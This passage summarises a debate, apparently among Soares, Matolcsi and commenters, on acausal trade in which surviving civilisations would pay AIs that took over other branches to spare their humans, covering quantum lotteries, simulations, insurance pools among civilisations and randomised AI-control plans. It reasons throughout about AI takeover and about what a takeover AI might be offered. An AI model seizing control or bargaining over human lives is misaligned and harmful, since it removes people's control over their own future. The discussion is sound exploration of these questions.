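The survivors could reward one kind of AI in each branch, chosen by a quantum lottery. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of AI, and humanity survives in half the branches by weight. Each surviving civilisation draws one kind and offers it ten planets. The obelisk builder then rules one thousandth of the lost branches, where it gives up one planet, and collects ten planets in one thousandth of the surviving ones. It gains as much for each planet it gives up as it would if it were the only kind of AI.

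Soares raised a harder version of the problem, in which survivors know roughly what a doomed civilisation looks like but can't tell which ones exist and which merely could have. He compared their task to working out how a gas in a box was once packed into a corner. Anyone can describe an arrangement of the particles that fits the gas's current pressure and temperature, but almost none of those arrangements would return to the corner if their motion were reversed. If the survivors' list of plausible civilisations were 2⁵⁰ times too long, only about one payment in a million billion would go to an AI that had really won somewhere.

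Matolcsi answered that the payments don't have to reach exact copies of real AIs. For example, one AI might want paperclips and be in a real takeover, while another wants corkscrews and is in a simulation. If neither can tell whether it is in a simulation, both have a reason to spare their humans.

The two men continued the argument in private. Matolcsi proposed a bet on how a panel of judges would rule, and while they were settling the terms, Soares conceded that his objection about the list was wrong. The survivors could wait until a species near them was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that AI, which would certainly be real, as their sample.

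Soares thought this example also made the simulations unnecessary. If powerful neighbours are watching when an AI takes over, they can reveal themselves, buy the humans from it for one star, and give the humans a second star. He called this a sale to local aliens, and expected the outcome to be weird rather than nice, because most buyers would have purposes of their own. He accepted that some buyers might be honouring an agreement, and that their share was not vanishingly small. Matolcsi would still want survivors to run simulations, to help people whose AI finds no friendly aliens within reach.

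### Insurance among civilisations

Another participant recast the trade as insurance. Suppose there are three inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of losing control to an AI. They agree that any planet that keeps control will use up to a thousandth of its resources, a very small premium, to save the others. If their chances are independent, at least one planet keeps control 87.5% of the time and everybody lives, so the agreement raises each planet's chance of survival from 50% to 87.5%.

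The policy is worth much less if the planets all succeed or all fail together, because their chance of survival then stays at 50% however many join. Soares feared that civilisations like ours are close to this position, because they face the same technical problem and have similar weaknesses.

A large pool can work even if all but a few of its members fail. The participant thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of the civilisations that look like ours would keep control of their AI. Each of these would have to rescue up to 999 others. If one rescue used a hundred-millionth of a civilisation's resources, Matolcsi's figure for a year's delay, 999 rescues would use about 0.001%.

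Soares argued that a competent civilisation wouldn't join such a pool. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour and wants to share health insurance with people who never smoked. The non-smokers may give him money out of kindness, but they won't sign the contract. The participant replied that everyone would have signed at the age of ten, before they knew who would smoke. A civilisation that doesn't yet know how competent it is would likewise want the deal.

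Soares wasn't persuaded, because a contract that becomes void if the customer reads the small print looked to him like a swindle. He expected competent civilisations to spend their insurance budget on something better, perhaps a bargain with the AI that their own rebels would be most likely to build. He thought the doomed would mostly have to depend on charity.

One commenter wanted to extend the trade to parties that might turn out not to exist. If humanity built a friendly AI, that AI would repay those who had rescued lost civilisations. If building one was always too hard, no such AI exists in any branch with appreciable weight. The commenter argued that others could still trade with it by discounting its promises according to the chance they gave it of existing before they worked out how hard it was to build. If that chance was 15%, a promise of 100 planets would be worth 15 planets.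 The commenter guessed that, if no rescue that took fewer resources turned up, some insurance of this kind had a 30% chance of saving humanity to a substantial extent after a takeover.

The trade means giving weight to a world in which the problem was easier than it really is. Whether a difficult problem could have been easy is a question about counterlogicals, cases in which a logical truth is supposed false, so the trade has the same difficulties as paying Omega over a digit of pi. One participant said that he cares only about the real world and saw no reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist.

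### Would they want to pay?

Soares also doubted that survivors would choose to use their resources this way. He guessed that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people gain from being together. If so, giving up ten planets to save one elsewhere would be a bad trade.

Matolcsi admits that the trade is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximize total happiness. It is meant for people who don't want their friends and their friends' children to die, and who would give up some distant planets to prevent it. The trade doesn't need many such people. If survivors divided the universe equally among the 8 billion people alive today, 80 people would own a hundred-millionth of it, which matches his figure for a year's delay. He would want more than that, to allow for the chance of human failure and to leave the AI a profit.

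He was annoyed by pessimists who warn parents that AI will kill their children but would not spend a billionth of humanity's future wealth on saving them. Another participant thought this misread the warnings, because most people also care about humanity losing its whole future, and a trade that preserves one planet would hardly reduce that loss.

It is hard to say what someone must value for the trade to make sense. A reader pointed out that if someone wants a society like Earth's to continue somewhere, one already does in the surviving branches. If they want many such societies, the survivors could fill their ten planets with people instead of giving them away. Someone else suggested that the survivors simulate people who are about to die and then bring them into the survivors' own world, which would not require the AI's agreement.

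The trade therefore best suits people who want these particular lives to continue in the branch where they are in danger. Matolcsi said that his critic was probably right about how coherent this is, and that such arguments had made him more sympathetic to maximising total happiness. But he still gives his wish for his friends to live more than a hundred-millionth of the weight in his decisions.

### What the proposal asks of people now

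Matolcsi hoped that publishing the plan would make it more effective, because an AI that read it would have evidence that people in more fortunate branches had thought of the same plan and meant to carry it out. He also wanted others to say publicly that they would contribute if they ever had the means.

Several readers warned against a firm promise. One thought acausal trade could be dangerous, perhaps because it invites blackmail, and advised people to promise only to think carefully about it once they were safe. Another doubted that people can bind their future selves. A child may swear to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, but he will ignore the vow as an adult. Matolcsi said a child who vowed to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures would probably keep his word. His critic replied that such a tiny share would matter more to far-future people who valued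 every planet equally than it does to us.

Matolcsi wants a commitment because he expects his feelings to change. He is afraid now, but after a million years of safety he might see no point in giving up planets for people he never met. He settled for a weaker promise. If humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening the danger was. He will then argue for the plan and put a significant fraction of his own resources into it, unless a serious new objection has come up.

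He doesn't suggest that anyone relax, since losing everything but Earth would still be a tragedy. The trade also depends on success in other branches. One participant said that it can multiply the benefit of solving the problem of AI but can't replace a solution. If the work people do now raises the weight of the surviving branches from 10% to 20%, it doubles both what survivors have for themselves and what they can offer to help the doomed ones.

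Later posts that link to the proposal include *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn’t civilizations randomize?*, from May 2025, and *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, from February 2026. Randomising might appeal to someone who believes in the trade. Suppose experts are 60% confident that one plan for controlling AI would work and 40% confident in another, and exactly one of them is right. If every civilisation follows the likelier plan, there is a 40% chance that they all fail and nobody is left to bargain for a rescue. If each civilisation instead uses radioactive decay to choose between the plans with even odds, half the branches survive whichever plan is right, and the survivors can bargain for the other half. But if the AIs in the lost branches refuse to trade, randomising only lowers the expected share of branches that survive from 60% to 50%.
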